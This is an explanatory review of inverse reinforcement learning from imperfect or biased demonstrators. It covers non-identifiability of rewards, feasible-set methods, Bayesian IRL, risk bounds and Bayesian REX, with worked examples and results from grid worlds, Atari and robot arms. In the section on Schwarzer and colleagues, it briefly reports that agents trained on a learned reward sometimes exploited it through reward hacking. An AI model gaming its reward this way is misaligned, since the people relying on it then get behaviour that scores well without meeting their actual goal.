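Adding the human recordings hardly changed the scores of inverse soft-Q learning, but raised IRLEED's by 18 per cent on Space Invaders and 16 per cent on Q*bert. The human players were better than the agent, so IRLEED's improvement had little to do with separating good players from bad ones. The human recordings were hard to use because they came from screenshots of a web browser, with different colours and a different frame rate from the game the policy had to play. IRLEED worked better with a mixture of sources, but its policies still scored well below the demonstrations.

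Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the grid world, so the Atari scores do not show whether IRLEED separated the shared goal from the biases. The paper also gives no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard IRL.

### Three explanations that always fit

The ambiguity in IRLEED is a mild case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a learner that makes no assumption about how good people are at getting what they want. They define a planner as a function p that turns a person's reward R into a policy p(R) and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, and has to work out both p and R.

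Any reward R can then fit the behaviour perfectly, because R can be paired with a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate planner-reward pairs. The last column applies them to a Breakout player who often misses the ball.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed policy under any reward | 0 everywhere | The player wants nothing and presses these buttons regardless |
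| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the player takes, 0 for any other | The player wants to press exactly these buttons, and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the player takes, 0 for any other | The player wants to avoid pressing exactly these buttons, and always fails |

The sensible explanation is that the player wants to break bricks (the reward R) and is slow (the planner p). A player with the reward −R, whose planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, fits the demonstrations equally well.

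More observation cannot help, since the learner already predicts every action. This makes the problem worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, much of which disappears if the learner can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the result, compares the problem with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. The choice between rewards still matters, because the learner then maximises the one it picks. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the learner follows, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and −1 in an unknown order, the worst shortfall is 2, and even tossing a coin leaves an expected shortfall of 1.

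### Why simplicity does not help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward.

The shortest program that outputs a planner and reward fitting the policy needs only a few more lines to apply the planner to the reward and produce that policy. A few more lines can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by assigning a reward of 1 to each action the policy takes. The programs for degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Negating both the planner and the reward also gives a pair about as short as the original, because it adds only two minus signs. Preferring short programs does not rule out any of these pairs.

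The proof assumes a reasonable programming language in which these steps are short. Only someone who already knew the true explanation could design a language that writes it as a single 0 and everything else at great length.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. They give an argument for this but no proof. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so observed behaviour alone does not supply this information.

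They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's preferences or rationality that do not come from observing behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

### Assuming a form of noise

The most common approach is to fix the planner's form in advance. Tangkaratt and colleagues use Gaussian noise, and Beliaev and Pedarsani use the Boltzmann formula. In that formula, requiring β to be nonnegative rules out a demonstrator who minimizes the negated reward. If β is above zero, the planner also responds to its reward, which rules out a demonstrator who is indifferent to it.

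A wrong assumption about a demonstrator's skill can lead to a confident mistake. Suppose a player picks the worse of two actions seven times in ten out of habit. With a value gap of 1 and β assumed to be 1, a hundred such choices favour the wrong action by about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

Estimating a separate β for each person does not solve this. Suppose A is better than B, one demonstrator chooses A 95 per cent of the time, and another always chooses B. If the model assumes A is better, its best fit treats the second demonstrator as random, and the average total log-probability of one choice from each is −0.89. If it assumes B is better, its best fit treats the first demonstrator as random and the second as perfect, and the total rises to −0.69. The fit therefore favours B, because fitting β this way favours the more consistent demonstrator, even one who is consistently wrong. IRLEED's bias term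 can represent such a person, but the data alone do not show which demonstrator is biased.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical results on errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator's behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that, with unlimited data, the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right optimal policies only if the real demonstrator takes optimal actions more often than any others. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters.

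### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues instead collect behaviour in tasks where the reward is already known and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The network does not have to represent a planner.

Each training task has a set of recordings and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network compresses the recordings into a short vector that describes the task. Another part predicts a state's reward from this vector and the state, and training minimises the squared error of these predictions. For a new task, the network receives only recordings, and an agent trains on the rewards the network predicts.

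Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, the predictions converge to the mean reward given the recordings. A policy that is optimal for this mean reward also has the highest expected return achievable from those recordings. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training finds its best possible setting. It also assumes that behaviour in the new task comes from the same distribution as in training, so the guarantee no longer holds if people's habits change.

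They tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 1,280 training tasks. In one experiment, the agent had to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the demonstrating arm only reached towards the destination, like a person pointing. A score of 1 means the agent reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer than it started. Agents trained on the predicted reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward and 0 or less for cloning, GAIL and adversarial IRL.

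In other experiments, the arm reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's player who pursues the opposite of what they want. The method learned near-optimal policies as long as the goal could be inferred from where the arm reached. This does not contradict the theorem, because the labels contain information that behaviour alone does not.

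The labels are also the main practical limitation. With demonstrations that circled around a wrong position, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 states per task. When the labelled states did not cover the places an agent might explore, the predicted reward was sometimes open to reward hacking. All the demonstrators were programs, and the labels came from simulators with known rewards. Using the method on people would require tasks in which the person's true reward is known and they behave as they will in later tasks.

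### Declaring a limit on each person's shortfall

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which Kihyun Kim and colleagues released in May 2026, uses a weaker assumption than a noise model. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible return, and mistakes within that limit can take any form.

For demonstrator k, let d_k(s, a) be the share of discounted time spent taking action a in state s. These shares add up to 1, and r·d_k is the demonstrator's average reward. The best policy under reward r earns the maximum of r·d over all policies. If L_k is the declared limit, a reward is feasible for demonstrator k when

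r·d − r·d_k ≤ L_k for every policy's d.

Each of these inequalities is linear in r, so the reward functions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. Those that satisfy all of a demonstrator's inequalities form a feasible set, and the final answer is the intersection of these sets across all demonstrators. The size of a shortfall depends on the scale of the reward, so Kim and colleagues require the individual rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1.

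To avoid listing every policy, the program adds an unknown value v(s) for each state. For every action a, v(s) must be at least r(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The starting value, multiplied by 1 − γ, may exceed r·d_k by at most L_k. These constraints make the problem a linear program, which standard software can solve.

### A case with one state and two actions

Suppose the only choice is between A and B, with rewards a and b that add up to 1. The first demonstrator chooses A 80 per cent of the time and has a limit of 0.2. Their average reward is 0.8a + 0.2b.

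If B is better, the best possible reward is b, and the shortfall is b − 0.8a − 0.2b, or 0.8(b − a). This is within 0.2 only if b − a is at most 0.25, so b is at most 0.625. If A is better, the shortfall is 0.2(a − b), which never exceeds 0.2. The demonstrator therefore rules out exactly the rewards with b above 0.625.

A second demonstrator chooses A 95 per cent of the time and has a limit of 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.95(b − a) ≤ 0.05, so b is at most 0.526. Together, the two limits allow any b from 0 to 0.526.

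Adding a third demonstrator who always chooses B, with a limit of 1, does not change the set, because no shortfall can exceed 1. An extra demonstrator can never enlarge the set, and shrinks it exactly when their shortfall exceeds their limit under some reward that was still feasible. A bad demonstrator with a correct limit therefore does no harm at this stage, however many recordings they contribute.

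The remaining set still includes a = b = 0.5, which makes every policy optimal. From this set, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be worse, such as random play. With the first two demonstrators, this rule selects a = 1 and b = 0. If three people who always choose B join them, the average demonstrator chooses A only 35 per cent of the time, and the rule selects b = 0.526. An agent trained on that reward would always choose B. Every limit is still correct, but the rule assumes that the baseline is worse than the average demonstrator, and this is no longer true.

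### Two conditions for recovering the reward

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the feasible set comes to the set of rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. Both assume that the limits are correct and so never exclude any of these rewards. The gap in both theorems is the most that the truly optimal policy can fall short of optimal under any feasible reward. In the two-action case, the gap is 0.25 with the first demonstrator alone and 0.053 with both.

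The first theorem covers demonstrators who are nearly optimal. If d* describes the optimal policy, then

gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + L,

where d and L can belong to one demonstrator or be weighted averages over several, and ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The second demonstrator differs from the optimal policy by 0.05 on each action, so the bound is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The true gap is about a third of that.

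The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Let r̃ be a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a correct reward r′ and a demonstrator k that meet two conditions:

- Under r′, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of their limit, and does not exceed it.
- Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ raises the optimal policy's return by more than the demonstrator's.

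If such a pair exists for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. In the proof, the demonstrator's shortfall under r̃ is the sum of three parts. The optimal policy's shortfall contributes more than δ, the change in reward contributes a positive amount, and the demonstrator's shortfall under r′ contributes at least L_k − δ. The total is more than L_k, so the demonstrator's limit excludes r̃. For any δ above zero, a finite number of suitable demonstrators is enough to keep the gap within δ.

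The first condition requires the limits to be tight as well as correct. The second condition cannot hold with only two actions, because moving reward from A to B always lowers the return of the always-A policy at least as much as that of any other policy. The theorem is useful in larger tasks, where different demonstrators know different parts of the solution.

The gap measures how badly the truly optimal policy scores under the learned reward. A small gap therefore does not guarantee that the learned policy performs well under the true reward, which is what a user cares about. At b = 0.526, the gap is only 0.053, yet the agent picks the wrong action every time.

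### How likelihood and ranking methods stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct cases where the first theorem's bound is arbitrarily small, but other methods still infer rewards that are wrong by a constant amount.

For maximum-entropy IRL, the proof uses one nearly optimal demonstrator, who almost always chooses A, and many bad ones, who always choose B and have a declared limit of 1. Each bad demonstrator adds to the evidence for B. If the good demonstrator chooses A 95 per cent of the time and β is 1 for everyone, two bad demonstrators make the estimated reward for B 0.77 higher than the reward for A. Three raise the difference to 1, the maximum. With β set to 0.1 for the bad demonstrators, the difference still reaches 1 once there are 15 of them. The proof covers methods that fix each β from the declared limit before fitting the reward, but not IRLEED, which estimates β from the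 data and adds a bias term.

The counterexample to ranking methods has three actions, of which the first is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two take the second about 99 per cent of the time and the first otherwise, and one always takes the third. The data correctly rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last. In two of these three comparisons, the better demonstrator mostly takes the second action, so T-REX's loss is lowest when that action gets all the reward. The optimal policy for that reward has a shortfall of 1, the largest possible.

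The data in this case omit the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones, which a complete ranking would include. With those two comparisons added, the same loss gives all the reward to the first action. The proof therefore identifies a problem with partial rankings but does not show that T-REX fails with a full one.

### Grid-world and language-model results

The grid-world test used a 20-by-20 map with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent to another square. In the first version, demonstrator k knew how to use the first k portals, so the twentieth demonstrator was optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knew only one portal. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 runs from each demonstrator and averaged the results over 20 random maps. The table shows how far the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward falls short, so lower is better.

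| Version | Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing knowledge | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to knowing the whole map. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved because most recordings at any given portal came from people who did not know how to use that portal.

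Two features of the test weaken the evidence. A reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect 0 on this measure, and Kim and colleagues do not report how well an agent performs after training on the inferred rewards. They also gave every demonstrator, including the optimal one, the same limit of 0.1, so the test shows the value of intersecting the sets but not of knowing who is more skilled.

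For the language-model test, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above an answer with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this happened 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues assign to a constant reward.

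Part of this advantage probably comes from the baseline. The feasible-set method favours rewards that separate the demonstrators from a baseline, which in this test was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. The baseline therefore provided direct evidence that "unknown" is bad. Maximum-entropy IRL had no such evidence, and "unknown" was the most common tool name in its data.

### Where the limits would come from

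Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may not be available in practice. They suggest tuning them, starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But measuring performance requires some knowledge of the true reward, which the method is supposed to find.

A limit that is too strict is also hard to detect. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the feasible set is never empty and the linear program still returns an answer. For the demonstrator who chooses A 80 per cent of the time, lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 removes every reward with a above 0.75, including the true reward if it is a = 1. At a limit of 0, only a = b = 0.5 remains.

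In the two-action case, an error rate can be used to limit how much reward a demonstrator loses. Someone who picks the better action at least 80 per cent of the time can lose at most 0.2, because no reward exceeds 1. In a longer task, an error rate is much less informative, since one wrong action can lose all the reward that follows. The limits are also in units of a reward that adds up to 1 over every state and action, and a robot operator would probably find it hard to state their own shortfall in those units.

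A team could instead measure people's skill on tasks with a known reward, as Schwarzer and colleagues do to get their labels. Knowing part of the reward may be enough. They cite a 2017 study in which Milliken and Hollinger estimated drivers' expertise from the fact that hitting obstacles is bad. A skill limit measured on one task may still be wrong for another.

Skill estimates could also come from automatic quality scores. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) scored recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm by the share of time the arm was making progress. They compared the scores with the judgments of three people who marked unproductive stretches in 50 recordings. The rank correlation was 0.61 for one definition of progress and 0.53 for another. This moderate agreement supports a rough ranking of the recordings, but a ranking does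 not measure how far anyone falls short. The scores also require a definition of progress for each task, so whoever writes that definition must already know the goal.

Yan and colleagues use the scores without inferring a reward. In their most consistent approach, they add a quality tag from 1 to 5 to each recording's written instruction, train a policy to copy the actions, and request quality 5 when the robot runs. This raised average success on 24 tasks by 1, 8 and 74 per cent for three robot models, compared with plain behavioural cloning. The largest gain was for a model that had succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

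## Bayesian inference from demonstrated actions

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward. Rewards that explain the demonstrations better get higher probabilities. Kim and colleagues' feasible set, by contrast, does not rank the rewards it contains, so choosing one requires a separate rule.

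### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The calculation starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function before the learner sees any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the task. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior fits better if most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior suits tasks with a few valuable goal states and many poor ones. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir built a prior that links the rewards of similar states because some differences between states stop mattering. For example, a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

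The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of the recorded actions D if R were the true reward. It is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of all the recorded actions, computed from the optimal action values under R. This product assumes that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout, which is false if the player is still learning or if the demonstrations come from several players with different skills.

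By Bayes' theorem, the posterior P(R | D) is proportional to P(D | R) times the prior. Converting these products into probabilities requires summing them over every possible reward function, which is impractical. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling avoids the sum because it uses only the ratio of two reward functions' posterior probabilities.

### A random walk through reward functions

The sampler wanders from one reward function to the next and spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, works on tasks with a finite list of states:

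1. It picks a random reward for every state and computes the optimal policy.
2. It proposes a small change to the reward.
3. It computes the value of each action under the new reward, assuming that the old policy still applies afterwards.
4. If some action now beats the policy's choice, the old policy is no longer optimal. The sampler then repairs it, usually in a few steps.
5. It divides the posterior probability of the new reward by that of the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, it moves to the new reward. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and stays put if it does not move.
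6. It returns to step 2, and the rewards it visits form the sample.

The demonstrator chose A seven times and B three times, and we set β to 1 and use a uniform prior. If the current reward makes A better by 1 and the proposed reward makes A better by 2, the proposal is 0.32 times as probable as the current reward, so the sampler accepts it about a third of the time. A reward that makes B better by 1 is 55 times less probable than the current one, so the sampler rarely visits it.

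To train a policy, the learner can average the sampled rewards. The return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the smallest expected shortfall from the optimal return. They prefer the mean to the MAP reward because the posterior often has several separate peaks, and the highest one may not represent the rest. The learner needs the full posterior if it must limit losses in bad cases as well as on average.

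On random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Both demonstrators were imperfect, since one had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

### The cost of each proposal

The likelihood of an action depends on how good the action is if the demonstrator plays optimally from then on, which depends on the rewards of all the states that might follow. With γ at 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of a goal square adds 0.35 to the value of a move that reaches it ten steps later. It may also change the best route from many other squares. To score even one recorded action, the sampler must therefore solve the whole decision problem under each proposed reward, including those it then rejects.

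PolicyWalk's repairs keep the amount of computation small in a small grid with known rules. Atari has too many possible screens to list, so each solution requires training a reinforcement learning agent. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate that a single sample would take more than ten hours of PPO training on a graphics card. At that rate, a chain of 10,000 steps would take over eleven years.

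Ramachandran and Amir prove that, given a uniform prior, the number of steps grows only about as fast as the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They consider this harmless because the learner can rescale the mean reward afterwards, but it does affect the inference. β multiplies the reward in the likelihood, so shrinking the rewards while keeping β fixed amounts to assuming a less skilled demonstrator.

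### Bounding how much a policy could lose

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the sampled rewards to estimate how badly a given policy might perform. For each sampled reward R_i, they compute the policy's loss,

Z_i = (best possible return under R_i) − (the policy's return under R_i).

They sort the losses and take a high quantile, the value at risk (VaR). At level 0.95, the loss is at or below this value for 95 per cent of the posterior. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights must add up to 1 because otherwise doubling the reward would double the loss.

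A quantile estimated from a finite sample may be too low, so Brown and Niekum use a loss a few places higher in the sorted list. In their grid experiments they ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth, leaving 495 losses. The sample 95th percentile is the 471st smallest of these, and the 478th smallest is an upper bound on the true percentile with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for a wrong prior or a wrong β.

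Their baseline uses only feature counts. If the demonstrator is optimal, a policy's loss is at most the largest difference between its count and the demonstrator's for any one feature. This bound covers every possible reward, including those the demonstrations make implausible.

Brown and Niekum compared the two bounds on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with optimal demonstrations. Both were almost always at or above the true loss, but the VaR bound was much tighter. They also compared the VaR bound with a theoretical guarantee that Syed and Schapire published in 2008 for methods that match feature counts. With one demonstration, the VaR bound averaged 0.94 and the theoretical bound 143. With nine, the averages were 0.13 and 48. No loss in these grids can exceed 10, so the theoretical bound was uninformative in both cases, and it would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. However, the VaR bound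 relies on the Boltzmann model and held in 98 per cent of trials, while the theoretical bound always held.

The driving experiment shows why implausible rewards matter. In it, a simulated car moves faster than the traffic on a three-lane motorway. Brown and Niekum gave the learner one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but hit nothing and stayed on the road. They computed bounds on the loss of three policies, averaged over 20 repetitions.

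| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the only safe driver last, because that driver spends more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The VaR bound ranks the drivers correctly because the posterior gives little weight to rewards for using particular lanes, which would make the demonstrator's random lane changes unlikely.

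The bound depends heavily on β. Brown and Niekum made the grid demonstrator take a random action 20 per cent of the time and tried several assumed values of β. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were tighter than the feature-count bound. At β = 50, the VaR bound was tighter still but often fell below the true loss, because the sampler treated slips as deliberate choices. Brown and Niekum left the question of how to choose β for a new demonstrator to later work. They also deleted repeated state-action pairs, since frequent pairs could dominate the likelihood. In a noisy recording, deleting repeats gives a good move made nine times the same weight as a slip made once.

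In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), the same two researchers propose using the bound as a stopping rule. A hospital robot learning to lift patients, for example, would keep asking for demonstrations until the bound on its loss fell below a set margin.

### One value function for all rewards

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) removed the repeated solving with approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL). Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation, searching a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

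AVRIL trains two neural networks together on the recordings, without access to the environment. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. The other outputs action values Q(s, a), which also serve as the learner's policy. For each recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training maximises

log P(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + c · log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The first term rewards predicting the demonstrator's action with the Boltzmann formula. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises a reward distribution q that is far from the prior. The third keeps the networks consistent with each other. If the value is 5 now and 4 at the next step, with γ at 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4, and the reward network should assign 1.4 a high probability. The weight c sets how strictly the third term enforces this consistency.

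In the true posterior, each candidate reward has its own value function. AVRIL uses only one for all of them, which Chan and van der Schaar concede is "theoretically suspect", but this lets it replace thousands of training runs with one.

AVRIL was tested on predicting doctors' daily decisions from the records of intensive-care patients. It matched 89.1 per cent of decisions about ventilators, compared with 87.3 per cent for behavioural cloning and 88.2 per cent for the best other method. With antibiotics included, the figures were 75.4, 70.0 and 71.6 per cent, in the same order. A new policy trained on AVRIL's reward matched 87.5 per cent of ventilator decisions and 71.8 per cent with antibiotics included. The records don't contain the true reward, so agreement with doctors cannot show that the inferred reward is correct.

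On three control tasks, including a lunar lander, AVRIL performed as well as the demonstrator, though it sometimes needed more demonstrations than dedicated imitation methods. In a small grid, its uncertainty was highest where the demonstrator had not been, as it should be for a Bayesian method. Chan and van der Schaar did not compare it with earlier Bayesian methods, which were too slow for the main tasks, so the accuracy of its posterior remained an open question.

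### Working backwards from values to rewards

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, checked that accuracy and proposed a replacement, QVIRL, in August 2026. It relies on an asymmetry. Computing optimal values from a reward means solving the decision problem, but computing the reward from optimal values takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

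*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, a sampler that runs Markov chain Monte Carlo mainly over values instead of rewards. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk and outperformed AVRIL in continuous state spaces, but sampling still becomes too slow as tasks grow.

QVIRL combines the subtraction with variational inference. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each optimal value, plus a short vector that determines how strongly any two values are correlated. The correlations matter because uncertainty about one state carries over to the states that lead to it. The calculation needs several approximations:

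- QVIRL treats the optimal values as jointly Gaussian, although the true posterior may be skewed.
- The highest of several Gaussian values is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL takes the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, a technique that Clark published in 1961.
- A closed formula approximates the average of the Boltzmann probability over all the uncertain values.
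- In large environments, one recorded next state stands in for the average over all possible next states.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the posterior on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. They gave AVRIL the grids' transition probabilities, which the original version does not use, and tuned its weight c on ten other grids. In the table, returns are scaled so that random play scores 0 and the optimal policy under the true reward scores 100. The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the method's own posterior.

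| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Return of mean-reward policy | Return of cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward barely half the time, and planning with its mean reward performed worse than moving at random. These results need not contradict the medical ones, because AVRIL's value network can predict actions well even when its reward distribution is wrong. The weight c is a large part of the problem. In a 3-by-3 grid, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty, while lowering it to 0.1 returned the posterior to the prior.

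QVIRL is less convincing for risk-averse learning. Under the reference posterior, its cautious policy averaged 49.7 in the worst tenth of cases, compared with 49.0 for its mean-reward policy, which is well within the error margins. Bajgar and colleagues infer that QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior, which a risk-averse learner depends on, less faithfully than its average.

On a lunar lander and a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached expert-like scores with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning or inverse soft-Q learning, the method underlying IRLEED. The other methods caught up at 15 demonstrations on the lander and 3 on the motorway. QVIRL's uncertainty also helped to choose the starting states for further demonstrations. QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk at this on the grids, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests for demonstrations.

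A wrong β also harms QVIRL. In other grid experiments, Bajgar and colleagues tested each of the four assumed values of β on demonstrators at four skill levels. With little data, QVIRL did best when β was set too low for the demonstrator's skill. Overall, underestimating β slightly was safer than overestimating it, which agrees with Brown and Niekum's result at β = 50.

### Pong and Space Invaders from pixels

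QVIRL can learn from raw Atari screens. Training on one graphics card took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders, both less than the 2020 estimate for a single posterior sample. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations by a near-optimal agent. The last two columns give the average log-probability that each method assigned to the expert's actions in new games (higher is better).

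| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-probability, Pong | Log-probability, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |
| Inverse soft-Q learning | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |

QVIRL roughly matched inverse soft-Q learning, which infers a single value function without estimating uncertainty. The Pong scores are weak evidence about reward inference, since plain behavioral cloning came within two points of the maximum score of 21.

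QVIRL's predictions are much better than the other methods', but still poor. Both games have six actions, so guessing each with equal probability would score −1.79. If the figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, all four methods did worse than guessing. The other three did much worse because they gave high probability to the wrong actions.

No reference posterior exists for either game, so the experiment cannot show whether QVIRL's uncertainty is as accurate there as on the grids. For the prior, Bajgar and colleagues hand-designed a measure of similarity between screens, based on image patches and movement, and set its weights separately for each game. They gave QVIRL the same β used to generate the demonstrations, and all the demonstrations for a game came from one agent. They leave learning β from the data to future work, and a pool of players with different skills would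 need a separate β for each player.

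## Bayesian inference from ranked Atari demonstrations (Bayesian REX)

Ranking the demonstrations removes the need for a separate β for each player. Brown and colleagues introduced Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) in 2020. Like T-REX, it learns from ranked demonstrations, but it draws thousands of reward functions from a posterior instead of fitting a single one to the ranking.

In place of the Boltzmann probabilities of the recorded actions, Bayesian REX multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the ranked pairs, so the likelihood of a reward R is

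P(D | R) = ∏ exp(βJ_j) / (exp(βJ_i) + exp(βJ_j)).

The product runs over every pair in which game j ranks above game i, and J_i and J_j are the two games' total rewards under R. Computing these totals only requires adding up the rewards along each recording, without working out the best way to play under R, which is the step that makes Bayesian IRL so slow on Atari. Brown and Niekum (2019) had outlined the method in an earlier workshop paper, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*.

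### Sampling only the last layer

An Atari reward network has too many weights to sample quickly, so Brown and colleagues train it first, freeze every layer except the last, and sample only the last layer's weights. The frozen layers turn each state into 64 features φ(s), and the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where w holds the 64 sampled weights.

If the features leave out something that matters, no choice of w can reward it. As well as training on the ranking, the network therefore trains on four tasks whose answers are already in the recordings:

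- It predicts the action between two successive states, which requires features that track what the player controls.
- It predicts the next state's features from the present ones and the action, which captures short-term changes.
- It estimates how many steps separate two states of the same game, which captures long-term progress.
- It rebuilds the screen image from the features.

Two of these tasks need recordings of the demonstrator's actions.

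The ranking still matters for learning the features. With features from the four extra tasks alone, the final agents scored 0 on Enduro and less than 200 on Beam Rider. With features from T-REX's ranking loss alone, the agents did well on all five games tested, and on Space Invaders they did better than with the two combined. Brown and colleagues used both because the combination gave higher scores on three of the five games.

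### A hundred thousand rewards in five minutes

A recorded game's return is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the feature vectors of all its states. The program computes Φ once for each of the twelve demonstrations and stores it. Scoring a proposed w then takes twelve dot products of 64-number vectors (768 multiplications) and 66 pairwise comparisons.

If each of the 12 demonstrated games lasts 1,000 steps, a sampler that changed the whole network would have to pass 12,000 states through it for every proposal, or 1.2 billion for 100,000 proposals. Bayesian REX passes them through only once. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to train the features.

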